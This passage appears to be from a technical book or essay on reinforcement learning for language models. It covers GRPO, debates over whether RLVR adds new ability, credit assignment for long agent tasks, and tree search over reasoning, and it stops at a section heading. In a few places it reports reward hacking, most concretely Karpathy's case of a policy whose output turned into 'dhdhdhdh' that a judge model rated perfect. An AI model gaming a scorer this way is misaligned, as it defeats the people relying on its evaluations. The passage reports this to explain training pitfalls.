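Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero, so each attempt with the rarer outcome is weighted more heavily in the update.

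| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

For each answer, the fourth step tries to increase

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · (drift from a reference model)

where ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function holds ρ between two limits. With ε at 0.2, a successful answer brings no further gain once it has become 20% more probable, so a single lucky group can't change the model much. The last term is the same kind of penalty as in RLHF.

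GRPO does very little credit assignment, because every token in an answer shares one advantage. If a successful answer contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the update reinforces the mistake too. Such errors in credit can average out only over many groups.

### Why the starting model must already succeed sometimes

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls these zero-advantage groups and points out that they arise on the problems where the model most needs to learn. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds. According to Lambert, developers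 therefore often try out questions on the model beforehand and keep those it gets right about 20–80% of the time.

A larger group of attempts is more likely to include a success. With 16 attempts per question, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts produces at least one success in about 15% of groups. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, that falls to 1.6%. MuZero similarly never found a first reward to learn from in Montezuma's Revenge.

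Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this requirement with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Qu trained three small language models until they performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but never showed them a sequence that mixed the two. None of them solved any of 150 mixed test problems in 64 attempts each. After GRPO training, two of the models still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48%. Before GRPO, Gemma-3-1B had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, and those few successes were apparently enough for GRPO to work. When Qu showed the models 100 worked examples of mixed sequences before GRPO, one of the two that had stayed at zero started GRPO at 6% and reached 45%.

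A model with all the component skills for a task can learn from RLVR only if it sometimes combines them correctly.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model to show that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning at large scale, according to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The most informative part was R1-Zero, an experimental model.

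DeepSeek started from its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of imitating good answers. A short template required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but did not specify how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to using the markers. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models on these tasks because policies learn to exploit them in long training runs. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 answers each. The total was about 5.3 million answers, close to the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.

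DeepSeek measured progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students in which every answer is a number. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. (Some accounts, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the single-attempt score as 71.0%, which is the figure from the paper's first version.)

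The answers grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not depend on length. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one stage it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek presented this as an "aha moment", in which the model had learned by itself to reconsider. Part of the growth occurred because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, after which both length and accuracy jumped.

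Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give two more reasons for caution in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced "aha moments" before any reinforcement learning, and that GRPO artificially lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. The usual version of GRPO averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000. Longer reasoning is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. The rise in accuracy is much stronger evidence that the training worked.

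R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and later added reward models for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

By 2026 this recipe had become one part of a larger process. DeepSeek built the V4 models it previewed in April 2026 by training separate specialist models for different domains with supervised examples and GRPO, then merging them into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the merged model writes its own answers and learns from the specialists' scores for each token. Lambert writes that the same method gave Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash a much denser training signal than one score per answer. He adds that developers now mix checks, preference models and written marking criteria, and that since late 2025 the leading open models have reasoned while using tools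 instead of only before answering.

### New ability or more reliable ability

Accuracy on one attempt can't settle what RLVR adds, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and one that never solves it both look like failures. Researchers therefore use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c are correct, the estimate is

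pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%. If training adds new ability, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models get.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning usually doesn't add to the reasoning capacity of the starting model. The study compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead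 at 128 attempts. The starting models were also already reasonably likely to write the solutions that the trained models wrote. Six different training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model imitates the reasoning of a stronger one, did widen the range of problems the model could solve.

With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by guessing. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The starting model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing does not explain the result. Programming problems, where a guess almost never passes all the tests, showed a similar pattern.

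Researchers at Nvidia replied that the training had been too short and too narrow. Their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), had to overcome *entropy collapse*, in which a model settles early on a few ways of answering and stops producing the varied attempts that GRPO needs. To counter this, according to the Nvidia report *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the team sampled answers more randomly, let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, and penalised drift from a reference model that they periodically replaced with a recent copy of the policy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems for about 16,000 GPU-hours. Its single-attempt accuracy improved by an average of 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. ProRL's advocates argue that the narrowing appears mainly in subjects in which the starting model had already been heavily trained,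 such as mathematics, and that RLVR can expand a model's abilities elsewhere.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) ran a demanding version of the test on the ProRL models, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. On a hard puzzle about colouring graphs, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on one attempt, against 12% for the starting model, yet both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. The results partly supported the case for ProRL, because 39 of the 48 newly solved questions lay outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle the trained model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Training did expand the range of questions the models could solve, but the gains were small and the losses outweighed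 them.

To find where the gains come from, Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models from which their developers had trained them. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer, 82% of the change in accuracy came from changes in how often the models finished within the limit. When the starting models already had room to finish, the gain came mostly from being right more often. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that seemed to be of this kind and confirmed only 3.5% of them. The main physics set may have favoured this result somewhat, because Yang had kept only problems that another model, from a separate training experiment, could solve at least sometimes. Yang also tested 671 unfiltered problems as a check.

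In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a model from before training write answers to AIME problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. Much of the benefit evidently comes from a small number of choices about how to proceed. Those choices need not be trivial, since the rest of an answer depends on them.

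In *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), the researchers controlled which methods a small model knew before reinforcement learning. They invented an arithmetic puzzle that can be solved forwards or backwards, with each direction suited to one type of problem. At first, a model that had seen both directions chose between them at random. RLVR taught it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy on harder problems rose to at least 95%. Models that had seen only one direction never invented the other, and their accuracy levelled off at about 50% or 60%.

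### Where the two sides meet

The case that RLVR can teach models new abilities rests on combining skills. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two functions, f and g, but had never seen f(g(x)), learned the combination through RLVR. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can build reasoning paths that the starting model did not have. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 35% of the time. Whether that is a new ability or a more reliable old one is mostly a matter of definition, but the practical difference is large and grows with the length of the task.

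However, according to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on individual skills may not prepare a model to combine them, while training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills. The paper recommends training on checkable tasks with several steps. An agent that moves a firm's accounts would need practice at the whole job as well as at exporting and converting.

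A model's earlier training matters too, although the evidence conflicts. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at intermediate stages. They found that this widened what the model could do, and that narrowing appeared only when supervised training on worked answers came first. Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in mathematics without that supervised stage. Most of their models came from the Qwen2.5 family, which Liu and colleagues found could already reason well without the usual prompts. Those models may have seen so many worked answers in pretraining that the lack of a separate supervised stage made no difference.

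A few solutions from a teacher can also raise the limit. Cai and colleagues found problems that a model barely solved or narrowly failed to solve in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ideas came at least partly from the teacher, so the result supports combining imitation with reinforcement learning more than reinforcement learning alone.

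Overall, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues on what ordinary RLVR does to models with up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size in the many-attempt tests. RLVR mostly makes existing abilities reliable, and it adds new ones when the model occasionally combines its skills successfully. This finding may not apply to the far larger systems that proved long-open theorems in 2026.

### What this training shares with AlphaZero

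AlphaZero and GRPO both train in a loop: the program makes an attempt, an exact rule scores the result, and training makes better attempts more likely. But AlphaZero's network learns from a search, which can find good moves to which the network gave a low probability. A model in GRPO training usually learns only from answers it sampled, which helps explain why it rarely goes far beyond what it could already do. DeepSeek tried adding tree search but could not make it work at scale. AlphaZero's search also gives its network a separate target for every move, while GRPO gives one number for an entire answer.

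AlphaZero's value function estimates the outcome of an unfinished game. GRPO has no value function, so it can score an answer only once the answer is complete. Some developers keep a value function. For example, the open model Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained with PPO, which uses one.

RLVR also has no counterpart to self-play. Even two random players produce a winner in Go, so AlphaZero's first games contained successes to learn from. A random network would almost never solve a contest problem, which is why RLVR depends on pretraining. Unlike a self-play opponent, a fixed set of questions doesn't get harder as the model improves. Developers have to keep finding problems that the model solves only some of the time, because the training signal disappears once it solves them all.

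## Learning from tasks of hundreds of steps

GRPO can in principle train an agent on a long task the same way it trains a model on a contest problem, with one score for the finished episode. Long tasks are much harder to learn this way because any of several hundred actions can spoil the result, and the agent is scored only after the last one.

### How reliability per step limits length

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. An agent then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length that the agent completes half the time:

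n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

If doing the accounts takes 300 actions, an agent that is 99% reliable on each action finishes the job about 5% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable finishes it about 74% of the time. A test of single actions would show almost no difference between the two agents.

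Real agents violate both assumptions behind the formula. If an agent is 99% reliable at each step and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, so it has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69. Training can therefore help an agent complete longer tasks by teaching it to check its work as well as by making each step more accurate. But one error can also make the next more likely.

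Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without reasoning first. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If it had stayed 99% accurate on every turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

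Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, got worse as it filled with errors.

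Reasoning did fix this problem, at least on this task. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning were tested in their thinking mode, and their accuracy at turn 100 did not fall even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have weakened the habit of continuing whatever came before. The models may also have worked out each turn afresh. Deleting the record helped models that don't reason, which gives some support to the second explanation.

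The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still get the correct sum 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 failed after a handful when it had to answer directly. R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Real work is messier than adding numbers, and this test counts any mistake as a failure even if the model could have corrected it. But the results do show that reinforcement learning on short problems can make models much more reliable on long ones.

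### One score for hundreds of actions

Learning from the long tasks themselves is harder. Because GRPO gives every action in an episode the same advantage, one mistake can count against hundreds of good decisions. If an agent exports and converts the firm's records correctly but then overwrites the new file at its 290th action, the update makes all 290 actions less likely.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that his main criticism of reinforcement learning was how little feedback it provides. He called it "sucking supervision through a straw", because an agent may work for a long time and receive only a single number, which training then applies to everything it did. He said that a person who solved a problem would review the work and decide which parts had gone well, and that nothing in the training of language models did this. He still thought reinforcement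 learning was better than imitation, since it can discover solutions that no person would have written down.

Such errors in credit average out slowly. If an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, it takes about 800 attempts with the action and another 800 without it before the difference is twice the statistical noise. In a task of several hundred actions, many have an even smaller effect.

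*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, found that researchers across the field try to create a signal for each step, because a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

### Estimating progress before the end

The classic way to do this is to train a value function, also called a critic, alongside the policy. The credit for an action is then how much it changed the critic's estimate of the reward to come:

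δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is any immediate reward, γ is the discount, and V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the action. If the critic put the accounts job at 0.7 before the file was overwritten and 0.05 afterwards, that action gets about −0.65, while the export and conversion keep whatever credit they earned earlier.

The critic is hard to train because it has to learn from the same rare final results. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, PPO reached 54.4% success and GRPO 72.8%. With 7 billion parameters, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% against 77.6%.

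Critics provide something to learn from before an episode ends, which matters more as tasks get longer. Chengxi Taylor, co-founder of the London company General Reasoning, recommends them for this reason in AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), a talk she gave with her co-founder Ross Taylor. He described an unpublished project at Meta in which his team gave the critic a head start by initialising it from a model that had already learned to judge final answers.

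Process rewards score each step directly, usually by asking another language model how well the work is going. Karpathy told Patel that this had been disappointing because it isn't obvious how much credit half a solution deserves, and because a policy trained against a judge with billions of parameters will almost certainly find inputs that the judge scores too highly. He recalled a case where the reward on mathematics problems suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge hadn't encountered in training and happened to rate at 100%. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. He guessed that such training works for 10 or 20 steps, but not for hundreds.

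Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found a way to score progress without a judge or a trained critic. Their agents answer difficult questions by searching and opening documents, and during training the correct answer is known. After each search or page, a frozen copy of the original model reads everything gathered so far, and the method records how probable that model finds the correct answer. The remaining gap d is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. The basic credit for a step is

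δ = log( d before / d after )

A search that halves the gap d to the answer gets a credit of log 2, or 0.69. A search that leaves d unchanged gets zero, and one that increases it gets a negative credit. Over an episode these credits add up to log(d at the start / d at the end), so an agent can't get more credit by adding pointless searches. Each step also gets part of the credit for the next two, because a search may find a link that becomes useful only when the agent opens it. The final result still counts through the ordinary GRPO score.

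Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models in episodes of up to 60 tool calls and tested them on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 7.2% to 30.0% with GRPO and to 35.6% with TRACE. The 30-billion-parameter model rose from 8.4% to 36.4% with GRPO and to 42.6% with TRACE. TRACE's results depended heavily on its settings. When it gave steps credit for progress too far ahead, the smaller model scored 28.9%, below plain GRPO, though each variant was trained only once. TRACE also needs a short answer known in advance, which a task such as moving accounts correctly does not have.

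### Comparing attempts at the same point

GRPO compares whole episodes. Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, also compares individual actions taken in the same state in different episodes. It searches the finished episodes for identical states and groups the actions taken in each one.

In one example from the GiGPO paper, two agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop, reach the same page of search results. One clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. The other moves to the next page and never finds the product. GiGPO scores each of the three clicks made on that page by the discounted reward that followed it. With a discount of 0.95 per step, and a purchase straight after the right click, the scores are 0.95 for the right item, 0.86 for the wrong one and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their mean gives +0.35, +0.26 and −0.60. GiGPO then adds these values to the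 usual score for the whole episode. The wrong click's value is still positive because the agent recovered from it, so GiGPO ranks the three clicks correctly but does not discourage the mistake.

The comparison takes about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. On ALFWorld, Feng and colleagues raised the success rate from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 77.6% to 90.8% with the 7-billion-parameter model. On WebShop, the gains were about 11 and 9 percentage points.

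GiGPO depends on states repeating. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states came up more than once, partly because weak agents keep returning to earlier states. States repeat less often in web research. When Tao and colleagues ran GiGPO on BrowseComp-Plus, it did worse than plain GRPO with both models they tested, by 2.3 and 3.4 points.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) loosened the matching and added something close to the review that Karpathy found missing. When an agent's context window fills up, it writes a summary to continue from, and it must cite the earlier turns that mattered. Because a model could cite everything, the method checks the citations against the other attempts at the same question. Two searches count as the same if they return largely the same documents.

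- If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a turn, it gets extra credit.
- If successes and failures both cite it, it gets no bonus.
- If at least two failures and no successes cite it, it gets a larger penalty.

On BrowseComp-Plus, this raised Qwen3-8B to 40.6%, against 27.7% for GRPO, and Qwen3-32B to 47.0%, against 33.3%. Some of the gain comes from the summaries, which the GRPO agents lacked. An earlier method with summaries but no credit for individual turns reached 32.1% and 36.9%. The smaller model needed the check on its citations. When Yin and colleagues rewarded its citations without checking them, it scored only 28.9%, lower than the earlier method's 32.1%. The test had 83 questions, so the 8B model's 8.5-point lead over the best rival method is about seven questions.

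| Method | Test | Model size | GRPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 86.7% |
| GiGPO | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | 4 billion | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | 30 billion | 36.4% | 42.6% |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 8 billion | 27.7% | 40.6% |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 32 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% |

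(The two sets of BrowseComp-Plus results come from different training data and different selections of questions, so they don't show which method is better.)

Better credit assignment clearly helps, but the tests are much shorter than the tasks that motivate this research. Many papers use small Qwen2.5 models in ALFWorld, where an episode lasts at most 50 steps, and WebShop, where the usual limit is 15. ALFWorld scores are also nearly as high as they can go. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adjusts the balance between episode and step scores for each action, reports 96.88% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Whether such methods still help very large models on tasks of 500 steps is mostly unknown outside the companies that train such models.

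### Starting near the end

None of these methods helps much if every attempt fails, as MuZero's did in Montezuma's Revenge. A curriculum deals with this by starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them. An agent that makes the right choice 90% of the time at each step will complete a 40-step task in only 1.5% of attempts, but if it starts five steps from the end, it will succeed in 59%.

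In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) started the agent a few steps before the end of a successful record of each task. Once it could finish reliably from there, they moved the starting point back, and repeated this until it could do the whole task. They then trained the agent from states it had reached by itself, because otherwise it would have learned only the route in the record.

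Moving the start back makes the episode longer, which brings back the credit problem. Du and colleagues therefore split each attempt in two. The agent takes a few actions from the starting point, and then the method runs several continuations from where the agent ends up. The method credits the opening actions according to how many of their continuations succeed, compared with the average for other openings. It compares each continuation only with others from the same place. An agent that starts well and then blunders therefore still gets credit for the start.

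With the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, Du and colleagues report success rates of 90.1% and 96.1% on ALFWorld and 80.2% and 82.6% on WebShop. These rates are higher than GiGPO's, with the largest gap on WebShop, although the GiGPO figures come from the earlier paper rather than a new run. The method is demanding because it needs a successful example of each training task and an environment that can resume from the middle of a task. Both are easy to provide in a simulated kitchen, but for the accounts, a developer would need to save copies of the whole system at many points of a finished migration.

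### Attempts that are out of date when they finish

Long episodes also waste hardware. If seven agents finish in ten minutes and the eighth takes an hour, GRPO can't calculate any of the eight scores until the hour is over. Even without such delays, producing the episodes takes most of the time. *PEARL* (2026) measured this for an 8-billion-parameter model learning to fix real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench. Producing episodes took 81.8% of the total time, even though it used four times as many processors as training.

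Developers therefore have some machines keep producing episodes while others update the policy with the finished ones. An episode may then come from a policy several updates old. The standard correction weights each token by the same kind of probability ratio that GRPO uses, so a token that is now half as likely as it was under the old policy gets half the weight.

This correction is incomplete because, as *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out, it adjusts for the action but not for the history that led to it. The old policy also chose the earlier actions, and the current policy might never have reached the same situation. Small changes also compound over an episode. If each of 200 actions becomes 1% more probable, the whole episode becomes about seven times as probable. Agents may then stop using their tools or write until they hit the length limit, or the reward may collapse. *FlashREINFORCE*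 also drops the groups, so each task needs only one attempt and no episode has to wait for other attempts at the same task.

In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, a policy collapsed once its data passed a certain age, but a correction of this kind kept it stable. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes how an AI agent worked autonomously for ten days and reproduced the result for two sizes of model. Chengxi Taylor said that in her company's experience a lag of up to eight updates is normally fine. *Li²SAO* (2026), which trains agents on software tasks of up to 300 turns, also sets its limit at eight. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) discards attempts that are too old. Both systems also send new weights to agents that are still working, so an agent may begin an episode with one policy and end it with another.

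Allowing at most eight policy updates during an episode roughly limits how long the episode can be. If the policy is updated every ten minutes, an episode can last 80 minutes. A two-week episode would allow one update every 42 hours, and expensive processors would sit idle in between. A critic would avoid the wait, as Chengxi Taylor points out in the AI Engineer talk, but the policy would then also learn from the critic's mistakes.

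### Do laboratories train on whole tasks?

In his 2025 newsletter essay *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects), Lambert doubted that models doing long tasks had been trained with a reward for the whole task. He estimated that training then used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, while the long tasks people hoped for would need 1 million to 100 million. His example was OpenAI's Deep Research, which spends a long time searching the web and writes a report. OpenAI had said that it trained the system on tasks requiring a browser and Python, with the methods behind o1. Lambert took this to mean that reinforcement learning had made the model robust at the individual parts of the job, and that it worked for a long time because it was prompted and left to run, not because it had been rewarded for the finished report.

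Lambert inferred this from a short announcement, which would also fit training on complete research tasks. But he had broader reasons. Nobody knew how to write a good reward for most long tasks. Reinforcement learning also needs many tries at similar problems, and an agent gets fewer tries as the problems get harder. He compared training on long tasks to robotics, where training a whole behaviour from its final result is not the leading method. The best argument against his view, which he gave himself, is that researchers had once expected mathematics to require process rewards, but simple rewards for the final answer worked better.

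Technical reports since then show that developers do train on whole tasks, at least in programming. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open-weight model, describes reinforcement learning on more than 10,000 real software-engineering environments, as well as terminal tasks and searches with many steps. Its developers separated generating episodes from training because long episodes had left processors idle. Long episodes also caused a problem at DeepSeek, where an interruption to the training job could kill an agent that was well into its task. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), the company has run its agents outside the interruptible job since DeepSeek-V4.1, so an episode can continue after an interruption. This suggests that its episodes last much longer than a minute.

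Cursor's coding model is the clearest counterexample to Lambert's description. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model in environments that imitate real sessions with Cursor's product. When the model runs out of context, it summarises its work and continues, several times on hard tasks. Cursor trains on the end result of these long episodes, and it uses the crude method that Karpathy objected to, applying the final reward to everything in the chain, including the summaries.

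Lambert was still partly right, because some long-task behaviour does come from training on short tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model learned to adjust its effort by training on single answers, and that this effort setting carried over to long agent tasks, where it controls how much the agent explores and checks. The episodes with published limits are also much shorter than a real project. *Arctic-SWE* stops episodes at 100 turns and about 131,000 tokens, only just beyond the range Lambert gave for 2025, and *Li²SAO* stops them after an hour. The largest companies may use longer episodes, but they publish little about it.

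His doubts about rewards are most convincing outside programming. General Reasoning built a simulation called KellyBench, in which agents develop forecasting models and bet on a season of English Premier League football, starting with £100,000. Chengxi Taylor presented results in which every leading model lost money on average. She attributed the losses to the industry training models mostly on coding and procedural tasks, which have one or two acceptable solutions, and too little on open-ended tasks where other people are competing.

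## Searching over possible continuations

A language model in GRPO training learns only from the answers it happens to write, with no search for better ones. Since 2023, researchers have tried to add one by searching over possible continuations of a text, much as AlphaZero searches over continuations of a game. This has worked very well in formal mathematics but has been disappointing for training general reasoning models, largely because unfinished reasoning is hard to score.

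### From board positions to text

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the game tree to a language model's reasoning. The root is the problem, a node is the problem plus the reasoning written so far, a move is the next piece of reasoning, and a leaf is a complete solution. At each node, the model proposes several moves, and a value function scores the resulting partial solutions with a number from 0 to 1 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".

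The usual example is the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first move might be 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. Then 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. A first move of 9 × 13 = 117 would leave 4, 10 and 117, which can't make 24, so a good value function would give that move a low score.

The first move in this puzzle offers about as many choices as a move in chess. There are six pairs of numbers and six ways to combine each pair, which gives 36 possible moves, and a typical chess position has about 35. Text offers far more choices if each token counts as a move. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text has 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations, while a chess position has about 1,200 two-move continuations. AlphaZero's 800 simulations would not be enough to try every first token once.

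A search can ignore most of those tokens because they are very unlikely. The harder problem is that a single token has so little effect on the outcome. Whether a solution continues with "so" or "then" hardly affects whether it is correct, and no value function could usefully tell the two apart. A solution of 10,000 tokens also makes the tree 10,000 moves deep.

Larger units make the tree shallower but bring problems of their own:

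| One move is a | Options at each node | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Tens of thousands, few of them likely | One move barely changes the outcome |
| Sentence | Too many to list, so the search samples a few | The sample may not include a good one |
| Reasoning step | Also sampled | It is unclear where a step ends and whether it is correct |
| Tool call | Also sampled | The search must undo one call before it tries another |

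Tool calls are the most natural moves for an agent because each has a clear end and a real result, but many can't be undone.

### Early attempts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) introduced the best-known search over reasoning steps, in which one language model both proposed and evaluated the steps. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the method did much better than step-by-step reasoning and majority voting on the Game of 24, a creative writing task and small crosswords, though it used a lot of computation. The model did not learn from these searches, so each new puzzle required as much computation as the last.

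Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, added a trained value function and used the search's results for further training. Their experiments show how much depends on the judge. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the Game of 24, solved 12.7% of test puzzles without any search. With a search over its steps, the result depended on which model scored them:

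| Judge of the partial solutions | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, following instructions | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5, following instructions | 21.0% |
| Llama 2, trained as a value function on finished attempts | 64.8% |

Searching with the untrained judge was worse than not searching. The trained judge did far better than GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 was the stronger model overall.

The number of steps sampled at each node mattered almost as much. When Feng and colleagues raised it from 6 to 50, the accuracy of their AlphaZero-style search rose from 41.6% to 74.5%. At each node, the search considers only the steps sampled when it first expands that node, so it can never find a step that was missing from the sample.

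The advantage of search over simpler uses of the same computation varies by task. On chess endgames, search won 96.9% of the time, while generating several answers and picking the best with a reward model won 73.8% with about as many tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the best search method scored 52.5%, and a vote among several answers, weighted by a reward model, scored 52.3%. Using search to produce training data also gave little advantage on GSM8K. One round of training on solutions found by search raised the model's accuracy without search from 41.4% to 47.9%, while training on correct answers sampled directly from the model raised it to 47.5%.

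A later system, rStar-Math, ran the training loop for four rounds. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), Guan and colleagues had a small model write each step as an explanation with Python code, then ran the code to help verify the step. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 90.0% on the MATH benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview, and 53.3% on AIME. Small models can also reach high scores without tree search. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports 55.5% on AIME for a model of the same size that had only imitated R1's written reasoning, although that model had a much larger teacher.

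### Why tree search failed at DeepSeek

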